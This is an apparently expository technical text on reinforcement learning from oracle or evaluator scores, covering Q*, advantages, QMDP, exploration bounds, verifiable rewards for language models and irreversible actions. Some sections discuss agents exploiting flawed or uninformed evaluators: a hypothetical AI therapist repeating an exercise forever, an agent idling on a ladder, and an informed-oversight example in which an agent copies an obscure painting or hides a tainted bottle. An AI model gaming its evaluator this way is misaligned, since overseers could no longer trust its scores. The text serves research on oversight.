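Advantages are safe to add up only if they are accurate. Knox and colleagues (2024), whose work the same paper reviews, confirm that exact advantages preserve the optimal policies. But they found that agents did poorly in a set of episodic environments when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. The goal example suggests one way this could happen. With a discount factor of 0.999, staying has a true advantage of only −0.01. If a small error turned that into +0.01, the rewards for staying for ever would add up to 10, while going would still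 be worth 0.

### Paying for the means

In the goal example, the learner receives pure $Q^*$ instead of reward. A more likely mistake is to mix a little long-term value into an otherwise correct reward. Marklund and colleagues show that even a small mixture can produce the worst possible behaviour, though it might seem harmless, or even helpful because it encourages the agent along the route a person would take.

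Their example has three states. The *common state* gives a reward of 0, the *instrumental goal* gives −1, and the *terminal goal* gives a large reward $M$. At each step in the common state, an agent that tries to leave reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε. From there it can move in one step to the terminal goal, which returns it to the common state. It can also stay at the instrumental goal for any number of steps, receiving −1 each time.

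Take $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/15$. A round trip lasts 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19. That comes to 19/17, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best any policy can do. The general formula, which Marklund and colleagues prove in the extended version of the paper, is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average of −1.

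The instrumental goal gives low reward itself but puts the agent in a good position to get more later. The example has no discounting, so the paper measures a state's value by how much more reward the agent can expect from there than it would get at the long-run average rate. On this measure, the instrumental goal's value is about 16.8 higher than the common state's, and the terminal goal's is about 18.9 higher. If the agent receives these values as rewards, with the common state at 0, it gets about 16.8 a step by staying at the instrumental goal and only about 2.1 a step by making round trips. So the agent stays, and its true average reward is −1 a step.

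A slight mixture is enough. Marklund and colleagues consider rewards equivalent to

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V^*$$

where β is the degree to which the reward confuses means with ends. They prove that for any fixed β, however small, the best policy by the mixed reward earns a true average of −1 once $M$ is large enough and ε is small enough. With $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/15$, the condition in their proof works out at a β of about 13%. At that level the instrumental goal pays about 1.3 more than the common state, when it should pay 1 less.

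Under the mixed reward, the terminal goal still gives far more reward than the instrumental goal. But visiting the terminal goal sends the agent back to the common state for a long wait, while at the instrumental goal it can collect the smaller reward at every step. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in other environments where an agent can't often visit the states with high reward but can often visit states with good prospects and low reward.

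Marklund and colleagues also explain how value gets into learned rewards. The method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* fits rewards to people's choices between short clips, assuming that people compare the total reward in each clip. But someone watching a robot look for treasure will prefer a clip in which it gets closer, even if it finds nothing before the clip ends. Marklund and colleagues model such a person as adding the value of the final state to the rewards in the clip. They prove that the method learns $V^*$ itself, up to a constant, if each clip shows a single step, both clips in a pair start from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

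An omniscient judge would not prevent this, because the theorem already assumes that the person values the final states correctly. The method wrongly treats those correct values as rewards. The remedy is to change how the learner interprets the choices. Van Roy describes a 2024 proposal he made with Marklund to model each choice as depending on both reward and value, and to learn the two as separate functions.

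The clearest real case comes from Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, and finishing the level ends the game. The agent climbs to the top rung and stays there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues point to a video in which the learned reward is high as the agent climbs, which they take to suggest that the reward includes the value of getting closer to the key.

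In their more worrying example, which is hypothetical, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder and learns its rewards from choices between transcripts of professional sessions. Therapists often start by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then build up to longer periods. If the system receives reward for the short exercise but none after a cured patient leaves, it maximises its reward by repeating the short exercise forever. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorems on severe misalignment only for the three-state example, and they expect that real learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of the kind they define.

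### Two doors and an oracle that knows too much

So far the agent has known its situation. Now suppose it faces two doors, each equally likely to be the safe one. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the other gives −100, and opening either door ends the episode. The agent can also peek, which gives −1 and reveals the safe door, or wait, which gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. This is a variation on a problem that *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) describes, in which a tiger is behind one door and a pot of gold is behind the other.

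The oracle knows which door is safe, so its best action is always to open that door at once. An agent that learns by copying the oracle's best action sees it open each door half the time, and never sees it peek, because the oracle has no reason to. The agent therefore learns to open a door without looking, and earns (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45 on average.

Using the oracle's $Q^*$ scores seems more sensible. Over many episodes the agent learns what each action scores on average.

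| Action | Score if left is safe | Score if right is safe | Average | Score given what the agent knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| open left | 10 | −100 | −45 | −45 |
| open right | −100 | 10 | −45 | −45 |
| peek | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| wait | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7.2 |

Peeking scores −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and waiting scores 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent waits. The next day it has learned nothing and the averages are the same, so it waits again. It waits forever and earns 0, although it could have earned 8 by peeking and then opening the safe door.

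Waiting is worth 9 to anyone who knows which door is safe and will open it tomorrow. The agent doesn't know which door is safe and won't find out by waiting. An omniscient oracle's $Q^*$ is calculated by assuming that the action will be followed by the best choices of someone who already knows what is behind each door.

If the oracle announced its scores for both doors before the agent chose, the agent could use them to identify the safe door and open it. The problem arises when the oracle scores an action only after the agent has taken it, or when the agent has to act on what it learned from earlier episodes.

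A problem in which the agent can't observe the full state is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, use techniques from operations research to choose optimal actions in such problems. The agent keeps a *belief* $b$, which gives a probability to each possible state. Exact solutions are expensive to compute. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, observed that existing techniques could not find satisfactory policies for problems with more than a dozen states, and they examined several simpler methods. One of these, now known as QMDP, does what the waiting agent did. It solves the problem as if the state were visible and then averages the resulting scores over the belief:

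$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, Q^*(s,a)$$

Later researchers identify the same flaw that keeps the agent waiting. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) says QMDP assumes that the uncertainty will "magically disappear after the next action", so an agent that relies on it has no motive to gain information. The method also never underestimates what the agent can achieve, and in the door example it gives a score of 9 when the most the agent can get is 8. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) adds that a QMDP agent reduces its uncertainty only incidentally. For instance, if waiting carried a penalty of 2, its score would fall to 7 and the agent would peek, but only because peeking would then be the less penalised way to delay.

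QMDP can still be a reasonable shortcut when ordinary actions happen to reveal what the agent needs to know. Littman and colleagues found that all their simple methods came close to optimal on some extremely small problems but failed on a somewhat larger robot navigation problem.

The proper score replaces the state with the agent's history $h$:

$$Q^*(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(h',a') \,\middle|\, h,a \right]$$

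QMDP picks the best next action separately for each possible state and then averages, whereas the proper score averages over the states that the agent can't tell apart and then picks one action for all of them. An agent that doesn't know the state can earn at most 8, so waiting a day is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and peeking scores higher. An omniscient oracle can calculate the proper score because the facts it knows include what the agent knows.

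The oracle could also avoid the trap by reporting one of the other two scores. If it reports only rewards, the agent sees rewards of 10, −100, −1 and 0 and can work out that peeking is worthwhile. If it reports $Q^\pi$, it scores each action by what the agent will actually do afterwards. Suppose the agent's policy is to wait until it knows which door is safe and then open that door. It will never find out by waiting, so waiting scores 0 whichever door is safe, while peeking scores 8. The agent therefore switches to peeking. The oracle's knowledge of the doors does no harm in either case, because neither score assumes that the agent will act on that knowledge.

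### How much the evaluator has to know

If the oracle can serve an ignorant agent well by accounting for that ignorance, perhaps the evaluator need not be omniscient. Let $U(a)$ be the true value of action $a$ when followed by a continuation the agent could carry out. The evaluator has information $E$ and reports its best estimate, $S(a) = \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid E]$. The agent has information $A$ and picks the action with the highest expected score given $A$.

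Suppose the two began with the same *prior*, meaning the same probabilities before either learned anything, and that the evaluator now knows everything the agent knows. Then the *law of iterated expectations* applies. It states that if I average a better-informed person's estimate over everything she might know and I don't, I get my own estimate. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}[S(a)\mid A] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid E]\;\big|\;A\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid A]$$

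The left side is the score the agent expects, and the right side is the true value it expects. They are equal for every action, so an agent that pursues the score also does as well on the true value as its information allows.

Suppose the robot finds a bottle of plant feed from a batch in which 90% of bottles are good and 10% are tainted. Using a good bottle is worth 10, using a tainted one −50, and leaving the bottle alone 0. An omniscient oracle would score using this bottle at 10 if it is good and −50 if it is tainted. The robot doesn't know which it is, so it expects a score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. An evaluator that knows only what the robot knows would report 4 directly. With either evaluator, the robot uses the bottle, which is the right choice given what it knows.

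Omniscience makes the shared prior unnecessary. If a limited evaluator believed that half the batch was tainted, it would give a score of −20 to using the bottle. A robot that knew this would leave the bottle alone, even if it was sure that the evaluator had the wrong odds. The omniscient oracle reports $U(a)$ itself, so its score doesn't depend on what anyone believes the odds are.

The argument fails when the agent knows something that the evaluator doesn't. Suppose the robot's chemical sensor detects that this bottle is tainted. The evaluator has no such sensor and still reports 4, which is correct on average across the batch but wrong for this bottle. If the robot pursues the score, it will poison the plant, even though it knows that the action is worth −50.

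Ignorance can also make the evaluator too strict. If it believes most of a batch is tainted, it will give a low score to a bottle the robot knows to be good, and the robot will leave useful feed on the shelf.

In "Adequate oversight", AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano discusses what an evaluator needs to know, and he calls the difficulty of giving it that knowledge the *informed oversight problem*. According to Jessica Taylor's entry *informed oversight*, the evaluator's score should be an *efficient* estimate of the true value from the agent's point of view, meaning roughly that the agent can't predict which way the score will be wrong. The robot with the sensor can predict that the score for its tainted bottle is too high by exactly 54.

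Making the evaluator cleverer than the agent may not be enough. Suppose the task is to paint an original picture, and the evaluator is the better judge of painting. If the agent copies an obscure work that the evaluator has never seen, the evaluator may give the copy a high score. The evaluator doesn't know how the agent produced the picture, and even a very skilled one may not be able to tell from the canvas.

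Taylor considers the obvious solution, which is to let the evaluator see the agent's thought processes as well as its action, so that it can use all the information the agent has. But the evaluator must then understand something about how the agent's mind works, and Taylor would prefer a method that needs only weak assumptions about that.

Another idea, which Saunders attributes to Christiano in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, is to have the agent produce an explanation along with its action. Its score is then the evaluator's rating plus a bonus for how informative the explanation is. Saunders sees a problem whenever a good explanation would lower the rating. A robot that uses the tainted bottle and keeps quiet gets 4. If it uses the bottle and explains what its sensor detected, it gets −50 plus the bonus, so explaining scores higher only if the bonus is more than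 54. A bonus that large might lead the robot to choose actions just to have something to explain.

How much a limited evaluator has to know also depends on which of the three scores it gives. An evaluator that reports a day's reward only has to judge how the day went, while one that reports $Q^*$ or $Q^\pi$ has to forecast. When the evaluator has to forecast, the agent gets no benefit from seeing further ahead than the evaluator. Suppose the robot can tell that frost is coming and the evaluator can't. If the evaluator scores long-term value, it will see no point in moving the plant away from the window and will mark the robot down for the effort. If it scores each day's reward, the robot can move the plant and collect higher rewards once the frost arrives.

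## How exploration and the oracle lead to optimal behaviour

Suppose the oracle reports the exact $Q^*$ value of each action and the agent always observes its state. Whether the agent has to explore then depends on when it receives the scores.

The oracle might score every available action before the agent chooses. The agent then needs a very short method:

1. Ask for the score of each action available in the present state.
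2. Take the action with the highest score.
3. Do the same in the next state.

This agent acts optimally from its first step but learns nothing, so if it lost the oracle, it would have no more information than it had at the start.

Alternatively, the oracle might score only the action the agent has just taken. The agent now has to try an action to find out what it is worth. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of state and action, and all the entries start blank:

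1. If any action in the present state has a blank entry, take one of those actions and write down its score.
2. If none of the entries is blank, take the action with the highest score.
3. Do the same in the next state.

One try per entry is enough, because the scores are exact and already count everything that follows the action.

### A limit on the total loss

An agent that fills in the table will make mistakes, but there is a limit to how much they can cost. Let an action's *gap* be the amount by which it falls short of the best action in the same state:

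$$\Delta(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

This is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed, so the values of the states along the way cancel, as they did for summed advantages:

$$V^*(s_0) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Delta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The left side is the agent's regret, which equals the discounted sum of the gaps of its actions. The equation is a case of the *performance difference lemma*. The gap of a mistaken action already includes its later consequences, so there is no need to trace them separately. The equation also holds for an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns.

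At least one action in each state has a gap of 0, so at most $|A|-1$ actions there have a positive gap, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The agent takes each of these at most once. Over its whole life it therefore makes at most $|S|(|A|-1)$ mistakes, where $|S|$ is the number of states. No mistake costs more than the largest gap, and discounting can only make it cheaper, so

$$\text{total loss} \le |S|\,(|A|-1)\,\Delta_{\max}$$

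Since the number of mistakes is limited, the agent eventually makes its last one and acts optimally from then on. It can do this even if it never learns anything about states it doesn't visit.

The houseplant has three states and two actions, and the largest gap is 9.4, so the robot can lose at most 28.2. Suppose the robot leaves the plant alone while the soil is dry, then waters it, then waters it again while the soil is moist, which kills it, and finally waters the dead plant. The gaps are 0.5, 0, 9.4 and 0.4, and with discounting they add up to about 8.4. After that the robot leaves the dead plant alone, which is optimal in that state. The loss is within the theorem's bound even though the robot has killed the plant, so the guarantee may be of little comfort to the owner.

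She would have a better chance if the oracle reported advantages. An advantage of 0 shows that no other action is better, so the robot can stop trying new actions in that state. If the robot happened to leave the moist plant alone the first time, it would never water the plant while it was moist.

### A lock with twenty steps

A combination lock shows how much work $Q^*$ saves. The lock has 20 steps with two choices at each. A wrong choice returns the agent to the start, and the only reward comes when the lock opens. An agent that records $Q^*$ scores in a table makes at most one mistake at each step, or 20 in total. Even if it makes all 20, the failed attempts take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 actions and the successful one takes 20 more.

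If the oracle reports only rewards, every action scores 0 until the lock opens. An agent choosing at random succeeds about once in $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 attempts.

That comparison is a little unfair to the reward-only agent, because random play is a poor way to explore. The agent can see that some choices send it back to the start while others lead somewhere new. If it remembers this and heads for unfamiliar states, it too will open the lock with at most 20 mistakes.

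$Q^*$ has a much larger advantage when a wrong choice looks like a right one. Suppose the lock accepts all 20 choices before it opens or stays shut. Each sequence of choices leads to a different state, and nothing along the way shows whether a choice was correct. An agent that tries codes without repeating any needs about half a million attempts on average. With $Q^*$, a wrong choice scores 0 as soon as the agent makes it. Every later choice in that attempt also scores 0, so the agent can lose nothing more until it starts again. It still spoils at most 20 attempts.

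*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) proves a general result for branching problems of this kind. In its version, each end point has its own random cost. The expected regret of any method that learns from costs alone grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{SN}$, where $S$ is the number of states and $N$ the number of attempts. A method that can query $Q^*$ has regret at most on the order of $\ln S$, however many attempts it makes. It compares the two scores at the first fork, discards half the tree and does the same at the next fork. For a tree with 20 levels, $S$ is about a million and $\ln S$ is about 14.

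In less extreme environments the benefit is smaller. For finite environments in general, Sun and colleagues find that the regret guarantee for a method that uses noisy estimates of $Q^*$ is better than the guarantee for a good reward-only method by a factor of about $\sqrt{HAS}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an attempt and $A$ the number of actions. But both guarantees are upper limits on regret, so the comparison doesn't prove that the reward-only method does that much worse.

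### Scores with errors in them

If each score is right on average but contains random error, the agent can no longer fill in an entry after one try. It also can't safely discard half a tree after one comparison, because the error might make it discard the better half. It has to try each action several times and average the scores.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to stray, gives a sufficient number of tries. Suppose repeated scores for the same action all fall within an interval of width $b$, and the agent wants to rank $m$ actions correctly with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the best action beats the others by at least $\Delta$, it is enough to try each one

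$$n \ge \frac{2b^2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

times. Suppose the plant's scores can be off by up to 1 in either direction, so $b$ is 2. When the soil is dry, the two actions differ by only 0.5, and the robot needs 141 tries of each to be 95% sure which is better. When the soil is moist they differ by 9.4, and one try of each settles the matter. Close comparisons are expensive, though the robot also loses little by getting them wrong.

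Averaging doesn't remove a consistent error. If the oracle always overrated watering by 1, more tries would only make the robot surer of the wrong number. *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (2021) studies an agent that receives imperfect predictions of $Q^*$ and also learns for itself. An ordinary worst-case limit on regret depends on every combination of state, action and time step. The paper proves that a much smaller "fooling set" can replace these combinations if the predictions are very accurate and meet certain conditions, one of which is that they don't greatly overrate the optimal actions.

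With noisy scores, the agent also has to retry actions that look bad, because their early scores may have been unlucky. A simple rule is to take a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest average score. If ε stays constant, the agent eventually learns the right scores but never stops making random choices. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it chooses wrongly 5% of the time, so even an agent that knows the 20-step code perfectly completes it in only $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of its attempts.

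The remedy is to reduce ε over time, but not too fast. Suppose ε is 1/n on the agent's nth visit to a state. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so in any state the agent keeps visiting, it tries every action infinitely often and its averages converge to the true scores. Yet random choices become rare, with only about seven or eight on average in the first thousand visits. If ε is 1/n² instead, the probabilities add up to about 1.64, so the agent can expect fewer than two random choices in that state however long it runs, and it may never correct a bad early estimate.

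Some tasks tolerate constant exploration. *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) varied ε for an agent learning the Atari game *Seaquest* from its rewards. The usual value of 0.05 worked well, values below 0.02 gave poor results, and the agent still learned a reasonable policy with values above 0.2. The paper suggests that each action is so brief that the random ones average out over the course of play. In the lock, however, one wrong action ruins the attempt. The paper also considers choosing actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated scores. This replaces the schedule for ε with a single *temperature*, which sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher scores.

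### When the scores assume the agent's own behaviour

If the oracle reports $Q^\pi$ instead, the agent can improve by policy iteration. The same cancellation shows why no round makes the policy worse. If π is the old policy and π′ the new one, then

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) - V^{\pi}(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

In every state, the new policy takes an action that scores at least as well as the old policy's action, so none of the terms is negative. A finite environment has at most $|A|^{|S|}$ policies that pick one action per state, so the improvement has to stop. It can stop only when no action in any state scores better than the current policy's action, which means the current policy is optimal.

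If the agent sees only the scores of actions it takes, it has to keep its policy otherwise fixed while it tries the alternatives, because changing the policy would make the old scores outdated.

Exploration is part of the agent's behaviour, so these scores take it into account. Suppose the robot usually waters dry soil and leaves moist soil alone, but acts at random half the time, so that it takes the action it thinks worse on one morning in four. An oracle reporting $Q^\pi$ would score watering dry soil at 4.14 and leaving it alone at 4.25. The plant thrives in moist soil, but a robot that waters moist soil one morning in four will soon kill it, so the robot does better to keep the soil dry. If the robot acts at random only a tenth of the time, watering dry soil once again scores higher than leaving it alone. An agent that learns from $Q^\pi$ while exploring at a constant rate finds the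 best policy for an agent that will always explore at that rate. To reach the optimal policy, it has to reduce its exploration.

### Actions too numerous to try

A robot with two possible actions towards a plant can easily try both. But if it had to write a 100-word reply from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, it would have about $10^{470}$ possible replies. Even an oracle that scored replies in advance would be of limited use, because it would not propose any itself and the robot could only ever ask about a tiny fraction of them.

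The robot therefore needs a way to come up with candidates. Suppose each candidate is independently good with probability $p$. The probability that at least one of $N$ candidates is good is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is 0.01, the robot needs 459 candidates for a 99% chance of finding a good one. If $p$ is one in a million, it needs about 4.6 million. If $p$ is 0, no number of candidates is enough, even with perfect judgement.

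Scoring the parts of an action can greatly reduce the number of scores needed to find the best one. If the oracle gives the $Q^*$ of each word as the robot adds it, a robot writing a 100-word reply from a vocabulary of 50,000 words needs at most five million scores to find the best reply. Similarly, an agent can find a 20-step code by correcting one choice at a time instead of trying whole codes.

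### States that never repeat

Images on a screen seldom repeat exactly, so an agent that kept a separate entry for each one could rarely reuse what it had stored. It has to generalise, usually by training a neural network or another function to predict scores or choose actions in situations it hasn't seen. Generalising may fail even with a perfect oracle, either because the function can't represent the right behaviour or because its training examples come from situations unlike those the agent encounters.

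In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) deal with unfamiliar situations by collecting scores in the situations the agent's own behaviour leads to. Their method, AggreVaTe, has the agent follow its current policy up to a random moment and then try some action, after which an expert takes over and finishes the task. The action's score is the cost from that moment on. Because this depends on how the expert behaves, the score amounts to $Q^*$ only if the expert is optimal. The agent adds this example to all its earlier ones, trains a new policy to choose actions with low costs, and repeats the process. At the end it keeps the best policy it has found.

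A car learning to drive near a cliff illustrates the value of scores. A method that only copies the expert's actions treats every disagreement as equally bad. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight on, which is very easy to copy. A learner trained to agree with the expert as often as possible may therefore drive off the cliff at once. Even a rough estimate of how bad that is would prevent it.

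With enough rounds and enough data in each, Ross and Bagnell prove that

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\,\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$$

Here $J$ is the total cost of a task with $T$ decisions, $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert's. The error $\varepsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the average extra cost per decision, by the expert's scores, of the best policy that the learner can represent. If this error is 0.02 and the task has 100 decisions, the learned policy's total cost is at most 2 higher than the expert's. If the learner can represent the best action everywhere, the error is zero. The guarantee covers only the final policy, because Ross and Bagnell are not concerned with the costs the agent incurs while experimenting. The limit for the agent with a table counts every mistake, including those made during learning.

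Sun and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks and tested it on simulated robots. In one task, a two-link arm has to swing itself upright. A network with random starting weights almost never earns any reward within the 200 steps allowed, and in 6 of 10 trials the standard reward-only methods failed to improve. The network that learned from an expert's scores ended up 5.8% better than the expert. This was possible because the expert was a trained network that wasn't optimal, so it could give another action a better score than the one it would have taken. If its scores had been exactly $Q^*$, the expert would have been optimal and the learner could not have surpassed it.

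They also hid part of the situation from the learner, which saw only the positions of the links while the expert saw everything. The learner still reached 92% of the expert's performance, and the reward-only methods made no progress. By contrast, an omniscient oracle's $Q^*$ scores left the agent at the two doors waiting for ever, and that agent could learn nothing by remembering. The arm is probably an easier case because its network had a memory, and successive positions reveal how fast a link is moving.

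### Atari games with a judge

Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Reinforcement learning with value advice*, assume an oracle very close to the one in the thought experiment. Their oracle gives the $Q^*$ of any action in any state, but the agent has only limited access to it and must learn its own policy. Their algorithm, RLAdvice, builds on DAgger, an earlier method that asks an expert what to do in the states the learner's own policy reaches. They tested RLAdvice on three Atari games. The true $Q^*$ values were unavailable, so they used estimates from UCT, a planning algorithm that simulates many possible continuations of the game. They present the results as illustrating that the algorithm works.

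Daswani's *Generic Reinforcement Learning Beyond Small MDPs* explains why one would assume such an oracle. In a very large environment, an agent has to explore systematically to find a good way of representing its situation, but it needs a good representation to explore systematically. An oracle available during training removes this circular dependency, so a researcher can study representation without also solving exploration. Daswani's agent learned to approximate the optimal values with a simple linear function.

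A related experiment shows how hard the remaining problem can be. In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*, Guo, Singh and colleagues also used UCT to score actions. UCT plays well but takes seconds to choose a move, while their networks take about a ten-thousandth of a second. They had UCT play each of seven games 800 times, and trained one network to predict its score for every action and another to predict only which action it chose. The table compares the networks' average game scores with those of DQN, a network that learns from the game's rewards.

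| Game | DQN (rewards only) | Trained on UCT's scores | Trained on UCT's choices | UCT itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 2,405 | 5,342 | 7,233 |
| Breakout | 168 | 143 | 175 | 406 |
| Enduro | 470 | 566 | 558 | 788 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| Q\*bert | 1,952 | 12,755 | 11,574 | 18,850 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 1,024 | 2,273 | 3,257 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 441 | 672 | 2,354 |

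The network trained on scores did worse than DQN in five of the seven games, although its teacher, UCT, was much better than DQN in almost all of them. This may be partly because UCT's games don't include the positions a weaker player gets into. When Guo and colleagues let a partly trained network choose the moves while UCT labelled the positions it reached, the network trained on choices improved in five games. But both networks in the table learned from UCT's own games, so the missing positions don't explain why the one trained on choices usually did better.

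This is probably because a network can predict scores quite accurately and still rank actions badly. If a position is worth about 500 points whichever way the player moves, a network that always predicts 500 has a small error but gives no basis for choosing between moves. A table of exact scores doesn't have this problem, because it records even the smallest difference.

### How often the agent has to ask

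An agent that generalises well may not need many answers from the oracle. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL* (Amortila, Jiang and colleagues) works out how few are enough in one setting. The agent can ask which action an expert would take in the current state. The expert's value in each state is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and the agent has to find the weights. After each action, the agent can also return to the state it has just left and try again.

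The DELPHI algorithm starts from the most optimistic weights that fit everything the expert has told it. In each state, it looks for an action whose reward and next state agree with the values those weights predict, and takes it if there is one. If no action fits, the weights must be wrong, and the agent asks the expert. Each answer gives an equation that is independent of the earlier ones and that the wrong weights violate. There can be at most $d+1$ such equations, so the agent asks at most $d+1$ questions. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the task, and random outcomes multiply it only by a logarithmic factor.

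The agent still has to explore a good deal by itself, but the amount is polynomial in the number of features, the number of actions and the length of the task. Without the expert, it can be exponential in the worst case. Amortila and colleagues also prove that an agent limited to polynomial exploration sometimes needs to ask at least about $\sqrt{d}$ questions, or about $d$ if the expert's policy has a linear form but its value does not. It is not known whether the number needed in the original setting is closer to $\sqrt{d}$ or $d$.

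They note that asking the expert one question would solve most of the known examples that are exponentially hard without an expert. In those examples, only one of exponentially many actions is correct, and the expert names it. An oracle that only scores actions would be far less useful, because the agent would have to think of the correct action before it could ask about it.

### Language models and answers that a program can check

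For some tasks, a computer program can judge answers exactly, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known result or by running tests on code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the "reasoning" language models of 2024–2026, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before answering.

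*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) describes the usual checker, which returns 1 if the model's final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. The checker scores an answer only after the model has written it, and there are far too many possible answers to try them all, so the model has to propose good ones itself. Researchers often measure this ability by *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, pass@k is given by the sampling formula again, $1-(1-p)^k$.

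The paper compared models before and after this training on several sets of mathematics problems. The trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the original models consistently overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds.

For example, suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. With one try at each problem, the model's average success rate rises from 16% to about 48%. With 256 tries at each, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model has only a 23% chance of solving the harder one.

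*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why the checker doesn't help with the hardest problems. The model samples a group of answers to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If none is correct, training has no successful reasoning to reinforce, even if the checker is perfect. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will produce no correct answer in more than 99% of groups of eight.

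The paper argues that training on such problems needs some external structure before rewards can become informative. It claims that a *curriculum*, in which the model learns easier things first, can take a model beyond what it could do before. The silent 20-step lock shows why this could work. If someone enters the first 19 choices correctly, the agent has an even chance of guessing the last one. Once it has learned that choice, it can start one step earlier, and so on back to the beginning. It then needs at most 20 failures, even though it receives only rewards. However, whoever sets up these starting points must already know most of the code.

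*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects to pass@k because it counts a correct answer as a success even when the reasoning behind it is bad. The paper requires the reasoning to be correct as well, and by this measure it finds that training helps at every value of $k$. The objection is serious where answers are easy to guess. A model that guesses the right number once in a hundred tries has a 99% chance of doing so within 459 tries, without being able to solve the problem. But judging reasoning is much harder than comparing two numbers, so the new measure loses some of the exactness that made these tasks attractive.

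*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies changes inside reasoning models during training, cites evidence from Morris and colleagues that this kind of training may mostly activate or rearrange abilities the model already has. That fits the pass@k results, and is to be expected when the judge can only choose among the model's own proposals. This isn't a fixed limit, because training changes $p$, which the formula treats as constant, and what a model learns from one problem may raise its chances on a harder one. The pass@k results suggest that, with the standard method, these gains don't make up for the rare solutions the model loses.

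## When trying an action cannot be undone

An agent that records exact $Q^*$ scores makes a limited number of mistakes, but the limit is little help if one of them is fatal. Suppose an agent has ten actions to choose from. One is fatal, one is best, and the other eight are harmless but mediocre. An agent that tries to test all ten is certain to take the fatal one. Because the oracle scores an action only after the agent has taken it, the exact score will come too late for the agent to use.

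The agent does better if it can recognise the top score and stop there, for instance because it knows that nothing scores above 10. Mediocre actions don't end the search, so the agent's survival depends only on whether it tries the best action before the fatal one. If it tries actions in a random order, it dies half the time. With three fatal actions, it would die three times in four. If it faced a new choice with one fatal action in each of 20 situations, it would have about one chance in a million of surviving them all.

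No learning method can reliably avoid irreversible mistakes by trial and error. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes two environments. In one, action *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action *b* leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. The agent has no evidence about which environment it is in until it acts, so any method loses a constant share of the possible reward in at least one of them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can't safely try it or ignore it. An oracle that scores actions only after the agent takes them doesn't help, because the agent must choose its first action without a score.

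### Why trying everything is fatal

Much of reinforcement learning theory rules out traps by assuming the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) work out what happens without this assumption.

Their agent can't rule out any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They put values on a scale where the highest possible reward for ever is worth 1. An agent with policy π is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment and with probability 1,

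$$V^*(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

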